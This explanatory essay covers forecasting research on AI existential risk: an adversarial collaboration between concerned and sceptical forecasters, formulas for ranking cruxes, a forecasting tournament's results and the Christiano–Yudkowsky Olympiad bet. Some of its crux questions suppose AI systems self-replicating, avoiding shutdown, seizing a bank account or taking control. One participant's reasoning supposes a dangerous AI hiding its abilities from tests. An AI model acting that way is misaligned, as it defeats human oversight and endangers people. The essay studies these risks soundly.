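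The organisers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. AI counted as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

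Participants argued mostly in writing, on an online forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with somebody from the other side, usually with a moderator. The two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes, much as in a facilitated double crux. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute "flash" forecasts, and wrote four questions that participants were to spend about an hour on.

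The sceptics also read essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century could be the most important in history, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with experts on AI risk. The concerned group had no comparable programme. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

### Who moved

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
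|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. But three of the six credited events outside the study. GPT-4 had just come out, governments and the public were starting to take AI risk seriously, and at the end of May many leading scientists signed the statement on extinction. One participant halved a forecast of 60% largely because of these events. Of the other three, one had found that early humans wiped out fewer related species than expected, one now gave more weight to an AI takeover that leaves people alive, and one gave no reason.

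The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% because one participant, who was in the middle of the group at both the start and the end, lowered their forecast. If that person had stayed at 25%, so would the median. They said they changed their forecast because people had reacted to the risk more seriously than expected in recent months, so the most quoted sign of convergence is no evidence that the discussions worked.

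Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one only corrected a typing error. One sceptic raised their forecast after discussing whether AI systems would tend to seek power, then lowered it because they expected regulation to slow the technology. Another changed theirs twice because of the definition of the outcome they were forecasting. They raised it after noticing that a collapse before 2100 would count even if extinction followed later, then lowered it after working out that an economy under $1 trillion would mean the deaths of at least 85% of the population.

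The least worried member of the concerned group finished at 2.4%, close to the most worried sceptic's 2%.

### Did each side understand the other?

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the forecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI danger, or that the experts had spent too little time with intelligent sceptics. If so, eight weeks of contact should have helped. To test this, the organisers asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side.

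Each side summarised the other's arguments well. Sceptics said that extinction would need many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants gave the same three arguments when they summarised the sceptical case. The sceptics correctly reported the concerned group's arguments that AI was improving faster than people had predicted, that alignment is technically difficult, and that competition makes developers careless. One sceptic also reproduced the concerned group's irritation, writing on its behalf, "Their smug dismissiveness notwithstanding, the risk-skeptic team has provided no convincing argument" against one of the group's main worries.

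Rosenberg and colleagues report evidence that poor understanding and lack of engagement weren't the problem, and they call that evidence moderate in one place and strong in another. Moderate seems right to me, because they judged the summaries themselves, nobody ran an ideological Turing test, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. Still, anyone who thinks sceptics would change their minds if they only heard the arguments has to explain these sceptics, who spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could repeat the arguments accurately.

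### How to measure a crux

If the two sides understood each other, perhaps they disagreed because they expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test that, the researchers needed to measure how much any one event mattered.

The researchers rank cruxes by how much the answer should move somebody on average, weighting each possible answer by its probability. An event that would change people's minds a lot can therefore rank low if it is unlikely. The median concerned participant would have lowered their risk estimate to 2% if, by 2030, experts agreed on a theoretical solution to the alignment problem. But the same group gave this only a 5% chance, so waiting to see whether it happens would probably teach them little. The researchers call such an unlikely but reassuring event a "green flag", or a "red flag" if it would cause alarm.

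Their first measure, the value of information (VOI), applies to one person. Let *U* be the catastrophe and *C* the event that might be a crux. Then

$$\text{VOI} = P(C)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr) + P(\neg C)\,D\bigl(P(U\mid \neg C)\,\|\,P(U)\bigr)$$

where *D* measures how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log_{10}\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_{10}\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

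*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the probability doesn't change and grows as the new probability gets further from the old one. Here it is also the improvement that somebody expects in their forecasting score when forecasters are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened.

In the report's example, Alice thinks the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happens, she will raise her estimate of the catastrophe to 28%, and if it doesn't, she will lower it to 15.7%. For her, the value of information (VOI) of this crux is 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217, so the crux is about 2% as valuable to her.

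That percentage is easier to interpret than the raw number and fairer to the sceptics. The researchers chose logarithms because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a move from 15% to 18%. But under their formula, the second move still scores about nine times as high as the first. The first move scores higher, by a factor of about six, only when each score is expressed as a share of what an oracle would be worth.

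A sceptic's value of information (VOI) has to be small in absolute terms because today's forecast must equal the average of the forecasts that person expects to hold later. Someone at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already contributes the full 0.1% to that average. During the study, one participant said on a call that events in the next seven years had perhaps a 50% chance of changing their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that a forecast you expect to raise is probably too low already, and raised theirs tenfold.

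The second measure, the value of discrimination (VOD), applies to a pair. It subtracts the gap that two people can expect after they learn the answer from the gap between them now:

$$\text{VOD} = G(a,b) - \bigl[\,c\,G(a_1,b_1) + (1-c)\,G(a_0,b_0)\,\bigr]$$

Here *a* and *b* are the pair's present probabilities of catastrophe, *a*₁ and *b*₁ are their probabilities if the crux happens, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ are those if it doesn't. The gap *G* adds up *D* in both directions, which comes to

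$$G(a,b) = D(a\,\|\,b) + D(b\,\|\,a) = (a-b)\left(\log_{10}\frac{a}{1-a} - \log_{10}\frac{b}{1-b}\right)$$

The two people usually disagree about how likely the crux is, so the researchers combine their odds by taking the geometric mean. If *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ are their two probabilities for the crux, the combined probability *c* satisfies

$$\frac{c}{1-c} = \sqrt{\frac{c_a}{1-c_a}\times\frac{c_b}{1-c_b}}$$

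A positive VOD means that the pair should disagree less once they know the answer. With a negative one, they should disagree more.

### An invented example

In an example with made-up numbers, a concerned forecaster and a sceptic consider whether an AI system will take over a bank account by 2030 without being told to.

| | Chance that it happens | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
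|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 80% | 28% | 8% | 24% |
| Sceptic | 20% | 4% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Gap in points | | 24 | 7.75 | 23 |

The two forecasters are 23 points apart today. If the event happens, both will raise their estimates, leaving them 24 points apart. If it doesn't, they will be only 7.75 points apart. The concerned forecaster gives the event an 80% chance, so by those odds the expected gap is 0.8 × 24 + 0.2 × 7.75, or 20.75 points. By the sceptic's odds of 20%, it is 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 7.75, or 11 points. Under the study's method, the two probabilities would combine to 50%, giving an expected gap of about 15.9 points.

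Both forecasters can therefore look forward to the answer, since each expects it to move the other's estimate closer to their own. The concerned forecaster's odds imply that, on average, she will stay at 24% while he rises from 1% to 3.25%. His odds imply that, on average, he will stay at 1% while she falls to 12%.

All the narrowing depends on their disagreement about how likely the event is. Suppose they both gave it the same probability *c*. Each one's present forecast is the average of their two later forecasts, so

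$$a = c\,a_1 + (1-c)\,a_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad b = c\,b_1 + (1-c)\,b_0$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$a-b = c\,(a_1-b_1) + (1-c)\,(a_0-b_0)$$

The left side is the present gap and the right side is the expected gap, so the two gaps are equal. For example, if both forecasters gave the bank account a 50% chance and kept their other answers, they would start at 18% and 2.125%, and both the present and expected gaps would be 15.875 points. If one of the answers would reverse which forecaster is higher, the expected distance between them would be larger than it is now. The logarithmic gap *G* also can't shrink on average when both sides give the crux the same odds, though it can grow.

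A solution to the alignment problem is an example from the real data. Both groups' medians gave it a 5% chance. It would have moved the concerned group's median enormously but left the sceptical group's median unchanged, and the expected disagreement between the median pair rose slightly.

Different odds on a question aren't enough to bring the two sides closer either, because it also matters which side thinks the event more likely. The median concerned participant thought it 65% likely that the United States would adopt at least four of twelve AI policies proposed by Luke Muehlhauser, while the median sceptic said 15%. Everyone in the concerned group would have found the policies reassuring. If the sceptics were right that adoption was unlikely, the concerned group would probably end up more worried, and so further from the sceptics. For the median pair, this question widened the expected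 gap by 7.1%.

### The best shared crux

The question that did most to bring the sides together was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models can devise effective plans for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. The median forecast was 25% among concerned participants and 1% among sceptics. This question, in its flash or longer version, was the best shared crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

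Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that it happens | Catastrophe if it happens | Catastrophe if it doesn't | Catastrophe overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% | 22.9% |
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% | 0.20% |

Their combined probability for the crux is 22.17%, and the report says that the answer should narrow their gap from 22.7 to 21.48 points. That is a reduction of 5.35%, and it was one of the best results in the study. (The 5.35% refers to the logarithmic gap, and the researchers then applied it to the 22.7 points. Averaging the gaps in points directly gives about 21.7.)

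Blake's forecast barely changes whatever happens, so nearly all the convergence would come from Yael becoming less worried if METR reports nothing alarming. The gap should shrink to about 20.9 points by Blake's odds of an alarming report, but not at all by Yael's. So even this small reduction assumes that Yael overestimates the chance of such a report.

Five members of the concerned group would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 points if METR reported these abilities, but one, whom the report calls Ume, would have lowered theirs from 60% to 3%. Ume thought that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would either hide its abilities or use them to take over, so an AI that demonstrated them was probably safe.

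No other 2030 question did much better. However, the researchers never asked how people would respond to several surprises together, so ten events might do far more than one. Each person's own best question was worth 5.29% as much as an oracle for the median concerned participant, and 9.53% for the median sceptic. The LessWrong critic of double crux predicted roughly this in 2017, when he argued that reasonable people's views on hard questions rarely depend on any one thing.

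### Questions that matter to one side

The two groups mostly cared about different events. The table shows each group's median estimate of the probability that an event would happen by 2030, and the median value each group placed on knowing whether it would, as a share of the value of an oracle.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptical | Value, concerned | Value, sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
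| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group reports the three abilities | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could kill everyone | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
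| The US government requires tests before companies deploy AI | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that listing disagreements is not a reliable way to find cruxes. The groups were 70 points apart on whether the government would require testing, one of the largest gaps in the study, yet learning the answer would not have changed the median person's view on extinction in either group. The same was true of whether economic growth in the United States would speed up and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans.

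Each group's most valuable question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If five researchers you respect become much less worried, they have presumably learned something that would probably persuade you too, so this preference needn't be tribal loyalty. But seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers wouldn't have changed their own views at all. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views was no reason to follow them. For Vera, this suggests that a safety researcher's endorsement would do little to persuade Tomas, and that a worried superforecaster might do more.

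Participants even disagreed about what some evidence would mean for the risk of catastrophe. One longer-term question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic's forecast was lower than every forecast in the concerned group. Yet across both groups, ten people said that such growth would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no connection. Some thought the growth would prove that AI had become dangerously powerful, while others thought it would prove that people had managed to control AI.

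### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups looked much closer when the organisers asked about a longer period and more kinds of disaster. These included extinction, the death of half the world's population, and a large fall in human well-being, caused either by misuse of AI or by AI itself going wrong. A fall in well-being counted if the median country scored below 4 on a scale from 0 to 10, down from about 5.7 at the time of the study.

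| When one of these disasters happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group gave such a disaster a 40% chance and the sceptics 30%. (The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100% because the median of each answer can come from a different person.) So the sceptics also took the risks of AI seriously. Many found even their own low estimates of extinction worryingly high, and one called a 1% risk high. They also thought it slightly more likely than the concerned group did that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, for instance through a surveillance state. The sceptics' median for this was 4% and the concerned group's was 2%.

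Much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics attributed the delay to a long tail of tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and the possibility that societies would choose not to use powerful AI widely.

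The two groups agree less than the 40% and 30% figures make it seem, though. Someone who expects extinction in 2050 and someone who expects a miserable dictatorship in 2700 can both answer 35%, yet they would disagree about almost everything a government should do this decade. The groups also remained far apart on extinction in the same survey. The median probability that powerful AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and about 0.02% among the sceptics.

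### Is extinction the right question?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, found the focus on extinction confusing and possibly misleading. He thought extremely bad outcomes from AI were perhaps five times as likely as extinction, though his probabilities were otherwise similar to those of the concerned group. He raised the objection in a comment on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), a summary of the study that the Forecasting Research Institute, Jhrosenberg and colleagues posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

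Someone might think there is a 25% chance that AI permanently takes control from people, and a 5% chance that it kills them all. Under the study's definition, that person would probably answer about 5%, because a world in which a few hundred million people live on under AI rule needn't count as a collapse. Their answer would be a fifth of the concerned group's median, even though they fear almost the same future. One of the six people in the concerned group who lowered their estimates did so for this reason. That participant went from 65% to 55% after assigning a 10% chance to an AI takeover without extinction, and so was no more hopeful that people would stay in charge.

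The researchers had partly anticipated the objection by asking how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median was 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so the gap can't be mainly about whether a few survivors would hold out on remote islands. But this question was also about deaths, so it doesn't measure how far apart the groups were on the risk of losing control to an AI that leaves people alive.

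The question about when AI will replace humans as the main force comes closer, but Greenblatt found that unclear as well. He asked whether it would include cases where people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, slowly turn themselves into artificial minds, or choose AI successors they trust. Two participants could both answer 2045 even if one imagined AI seizing control and the other imagined humans giving it up willingly.

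His complaint about wording has some further support. The question was about existential catastrophe, but the report sometimes calls the answers probabilities of extinction, as does the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the public repository that contains the study's data. The people who wrote the definition therefore made the same mistake as Lohn.

### Must everything go wrong, or only one thing?

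The researchers also suspected that the two groups disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that elaborate theories about the future tend to fail. The concerned group started from the fact that, on most continents, many large mammals died out after a more intelligent species arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI will end a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, or that such a species will survive alongside something much more intelligent.

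One concerned participant said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned multiply the probabilities of the things that must go right for it to survive.

Two people can agree on the probability of every possible failure and still reach very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe. Suppose there are four possible failures, each independent of the others and each with a 20% chance. If a catastrophe needs all four, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If any one of them is enough, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, which is hundreds of times higher. Discussing the failures one at a time would not reveal this difference, so they would do better to ask whether a single failure would be enough.

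This resembles Tyre's idea of a generating belief. It would also explain why no event before 2030 was very useful as a crux. Rosenberg and colleagues can't say what causes the difference, but mention training, personality and social incentives as possibilities. They warn that each side's readers may find the other side's answers frustrating. Worried readers will see few specific refutations and many reminders that the future is hard to predict, while sceptical readers will see a lot of theory and few details of how the disaster would happen.

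### How much can 22 people show?

Each group had 11 people, so one person can move a median, as a concerned participant did by going from 25% to 20%. The researchers checked their ranking of cruxes by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the real participants, allowing the same person to be drawn more than once. A few of the concerned group's top questions kept their places, but the order of most of the sceptics' questions was largely due to chance.

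The organisers also chose participants because they disagreed. That makes sense in a study of why the disagreement lasts, but it left out most people with moderate views, who may be easier to persuade. Everyone took part remotely, and the researchers wonder whether meeting in person, or working in smaller groups with more support, would have gone better.

The lack of a control group matters more, because similar experts who never met a sceptic might have gone from 25% to 20% that spring anyway. GPT-4 might also have made the sceptics more worried while the arguments reassured them, so their median could have stayed almost the same even if the arguments had an effect.

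Nobody knows whether people can predict how new evidence would change their forecasts, and the study gives some reasons for doubt. One question asked about two AI disasters by 2030, the second larger than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said they would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 37% if this happened. When the organisers asked again and allowed an hour, the answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting forecast and meant that the disasters would have made them slightly less worried.

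Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their forecasts only a little. But after politicians began to pay attention to AI, three of these participants lowered their forecasts, one by 30 points. This is a small hint that people, like the language models tested by Reber and colleagues, aren't very good at naming in advance what their conclusions depend on. If so, a table of cruxes may be a better record of what people think would change their minds than of what actually would.

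### What has happened to the 2030 questions?

Nobody appears to have published a systematic check of the cruxes, most of which run until 2030. Even a dramatic result might change few minds. One question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the unsolved problems on Hilbert's list, or one of the Millennium Prize problems. The study's rules would require a panel to confirm that AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

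The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, with medians of 20% and 10%. But by the participants' own forecasts, such a proof shouldn't affect the dispute much. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% with a proof and 0.10% without one. The median concerned participant would put it at 20% with a proof and 23.75% without one.

By the end of 2030 it will be clearer which group predicted the near future better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should count when judging the groups' longer-term forecasts. A sceptic who correctly predicted that METR would find nothing alarming by 2030 might also be right about 2100, or might only have been right that seven years was too soon.

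## Do forecasting tournaments and bets bring the two sides closer?

Some forecasts about AI have already come due, including many by people like the sceptics in the eight-week study. Those sceptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. About half were superforecasters and half were experts on such risks. (One group had 80 members and the other 89, but the institute's own publications disagree about which was which.)

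The tournament had four stages:

1. Everyone forecast alone.
2. Superforecasters discussed the questions in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and could revise their forecasts.
3. The institute merged these into mixed teams, which argued and revised again.
4. Each mixed team read another team's written summary of the arguments, then made its final revisions.

Tournaments usually reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes. A few months before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. They proposed also rewarding people for predicting other forecasters' answers and for writing explanations that others found useful. The tournament did both,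 rewarding good predictions of other participants' long-run forecasts and persuasive written reasons, along with accuracy on questions that would soon resolve.

The table gives the final medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), which defines a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000. In the last two rows, the experts are AI specialists.

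| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Four months of argument did little to close the gap between superforecasters and experts on AI. The institute concluded that few people had changed their minds, even among the most active participants, and even though they could earn money for persuading others. It was puzzled that neither group had been swayed more by the other's estimates of extinction risk, which were higher among the experts.

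The two groups in the table differed in more than judgement and knowledge. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so many of the experts came from a movement that already worried about AI. Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, had published much higher estimates of the danger than the superforecasters. In the comments on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, one reader guessed that Samotsvety's members had thought about AI for longer and knew more about the technology, but warned that the two groups' questions were hard to compare.

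### The forecasts that came due

The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and the institute scored them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but superforecasters did so by more. This table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions.

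| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad gold in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. AI systems won it in July 2025.

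In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for MATH, and the forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% by June 2022. It scored 50.3%. That result came out as the tournament was starting, so participants had a warning, but most still underestimated progress over the next few years.

On the Olympiad question alone, the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times the superforecasters' probability. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions gives about 65 to 1, which would be overwhelming evidence in the experts' favor if the results were independent. But they are hardly independent, since most of them are explained by language models improving faster than people expected. If the four results count as one surprise, the ratio is nearer 2.5 to 1, which is decent evidence that the experts had the better view of how fast AI would progress.

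It is much weaker evidence about extinction. The superforecasters already thought AGI would probably arrive this century. They gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Suppose, crudely, that AI can cause extinction only if AGI arrives. Becoming certain of AGI by 2100 would then raise their extinction estimate only from 0.38% to about 0.5%. This calculation does not include the possibility that an earlier arrival would leave less time for safety work. Even so, a superforecaster could accept that AI is advancing decades earlier than expected and still put the risk far below 3%.

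The institute also found no clear relationship between accuracy on the near-term questions and beliefs about long-run risk. So neither Vera nor Tomas can say that the better forecasters agree with them. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute says it will look again when the 2030 questions resolve.

### Turning a quarrel into a bet

In November 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, about how suddenly AI would become powerful. Both were concerned about AI risk. Christiano expected a fairly smooth rise, with years of visible economic upheaval before the most dangerous systems arrived. Yudkowsky expected a jump with much less warning. They looked for an earlier event on which their predictions would differ, and settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

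To make a bet, two people have to name an event, a date and a judge, and in this case the effort changed one side's forecast. Christiano first thought an AI gold medal at the International Math Olympiad by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and the scores needed for a medal, though no new AI system had appeared that week. In a later comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano, who had competed at the Olympiad himself, described the change as a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in your own field, and "not really about AI forecasting".

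Yudkowsky put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) at 16% or more, and Christiano put it at 8%. No money was at stake. Christiano published both forecasts in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He also wrote down how he would change his mind if he lost, which people rarely do. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to about 50%. Because he already thought a gold medal was unlikely, the absence of one should have lowered his 25% only slightly, to about 24%.

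He also calculated that if an AI won gold, someone who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight, since his 16% was twice Christiano's 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano's relative weight would rise by a factor of only about 1.1. Others objected that neither man had spent long on the question, so doubling anyone's weight was far too much. Christiano largely agreed and moved the rule to a footnote.

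He acknowledged that the bet was mainly a test of his hunch about a field in which he had never worked, and that it would provide little evidence about whether progress is smooth in areas where many companies compete. He thought many other questions would bear on those matters, but he and Yudkowsky hadn't found one on which they clearly disagreed. They had also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a risk too, but found nothing that would resolve in time.

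Yudkowsky emphasised that they had turned to the Olympiad only after he had named several other events that he thought more likely if Christiano was right. These included the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, companies spending $10 trillion to train one model, and fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he doubted that many programmers would ever earn that much, or that anyone would spend $10 trillion on one model before people had had to deal with the danger of misaligned AI. He added, "I don't think worldviews usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined."

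### The gold medal and the hardest problem

As the deadline approached, the terms of the bet proved looser than they had seemed. Yudkowsky had once said "by end of 2025", while Christiano meant an AI built before the July 2025 Olympiad. Christiano therefore wrote detailed rules. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems, as contestants do, and had to earn gold from complete solutions, without partial credit. A company couldn't prepare a hundred systems and report whichever did best.

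In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that both models had solved the same five problems. The prediction market on the bet resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests, and this forecast narrowly held up. His rule picked problem 6 as the hardest unless, among other exceptions, it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. That exception applied in 2024, so the rule picked problem 3. A Google DeepMind system failed that problem but solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. It also took up to three days. In 2025 the rule picked problem 6, and both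 models failed it. If the forecast had defined the hardest problem by contestants' scores, the result for 2024 would have been different.

He had thought it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard, unusual combinatorics problems, and the problem that neither model solved was of that kind. But he was wrong to expect that if an AI did win gold, it would be a more traditional theorem-proving program in a year with easy problems. OpenAI's winner was a language model that, according to OpenAI, used only general-purpose methods.

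The medal may have shown little about the original dispute. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) says it revealed little even about AI's mathematical ability. The five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than any it had solved. A slightly different exam could have reversed the result of the bet with the same models. After the market resolved, a commenter on the original post wrote that they had lost track of what had caused the disagreement.

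Yudkowsky had won even though his forecast, taken at face value, also made the event unlikely. When Christiano published the bet, the price on a public play-money market was briefly 58%, and a trader who thought that far too high pushed it down to 40%. In hindsight, both prices look better than the forecasts of 8% and 16%.

The exercise still separated several claims that "AI will be good at maths soon" combines. An AI might win gold with or without solving the hardest problem, and by general methods or special tricks, and either way the win might have little economic effect. Vera and Tomas could separate their own claims by trying to bet on whether "AI will get out of control" by 2030. They would first have to decide whether a program that copies itself to another server counts, and they might learn more about each other's views from that conversation than from the result of the bet.

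### Do people change their minds when their forecasts fail?

In the 1980s and 1990s, Philip Tetlock asked political experts in advance how much they would revise their views if events went against them. Afterward, the experts whose forecasts had come true had revised their views roughly as promised, while those who had been wrong had revised theirs much less. Many of the experts who had been wrong said they had almost been right or would be right later.

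AI forecasters have at least been willing to admit errors. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes Alexander Wei, who announced the medal, recalling that in 2021 Steinhardt, then his doctoral supervisor, made him forecast AI's progress in mathematics. Wei predicted a score of 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic. But he spent much of the time after making that forecast watching such models improve up close, so its failure may have had little to do with his change of mind.

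Christiano's case is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026), by November 2026 he thought AI might take control within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause. This was a large change from 2022, when he gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040. His view moved in the direction he had promised, but nobody can say how much of the change was due to the bet, because sixteen months had passed since the medal and METR had just published its findings about the speed of research at Anthropic.

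The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He withdrew that claim in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after AI systems took five of the top ten places in a major forecasting competition. His correction is unusual because it is specific and easy to check. He also works with a company that sells AI forecasts, so he has little to lose by holding the new opinion.

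This result also bears on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions. Their prediction is compatible with AI equalling people, but perhaps not with AI beating them, and they also count a person using AI as human. Their essay didn't specify how large a margin would prove them wrong, so either side could still claim to be right.

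Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes, changed its estimate more sharply. In spring 2026 its members forecast when there would be an AI "much better than the best human at every cognitive task", assuming no deliberate slowdown and no other catastrophe. Their individual medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, and Sentinel used the middle one, 2031, as the group's estimate. Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the group's estimate had moved to about 2028 by November.

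With only five forecasters, the group's median date is one person's forecast. The gap between 2030 and 2050 also shows that people who work together every week and follow the same news can still disagree by twenty years. More importantly, no forecast for 2031 could have been proved wrong in 2026. Sentinel's members changed their minds because of new evidence about the pace of AI research, as Lifland and colleagues did that month, not because their earlier forecasts had failed.

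Mowshowitz complains that many of November's revisions look like late corrections by people who should have revised earlier. The AI companies had been describing their faster pace for months, and he thinks METR's visit to Anthropic should have surprised few people who had been paying attention. If he is right, people already had plenty of evidence but were waiting for someone they trusted to confirm it. That would fit the eight-week study, in which each side's most valuable question was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

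### Eighteen months of missed forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many of these forecasts, including his own. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most, that AI experts had also underestimated it, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected rapid progress but still underestimated it on several questions.

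| Question | Who forecast | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

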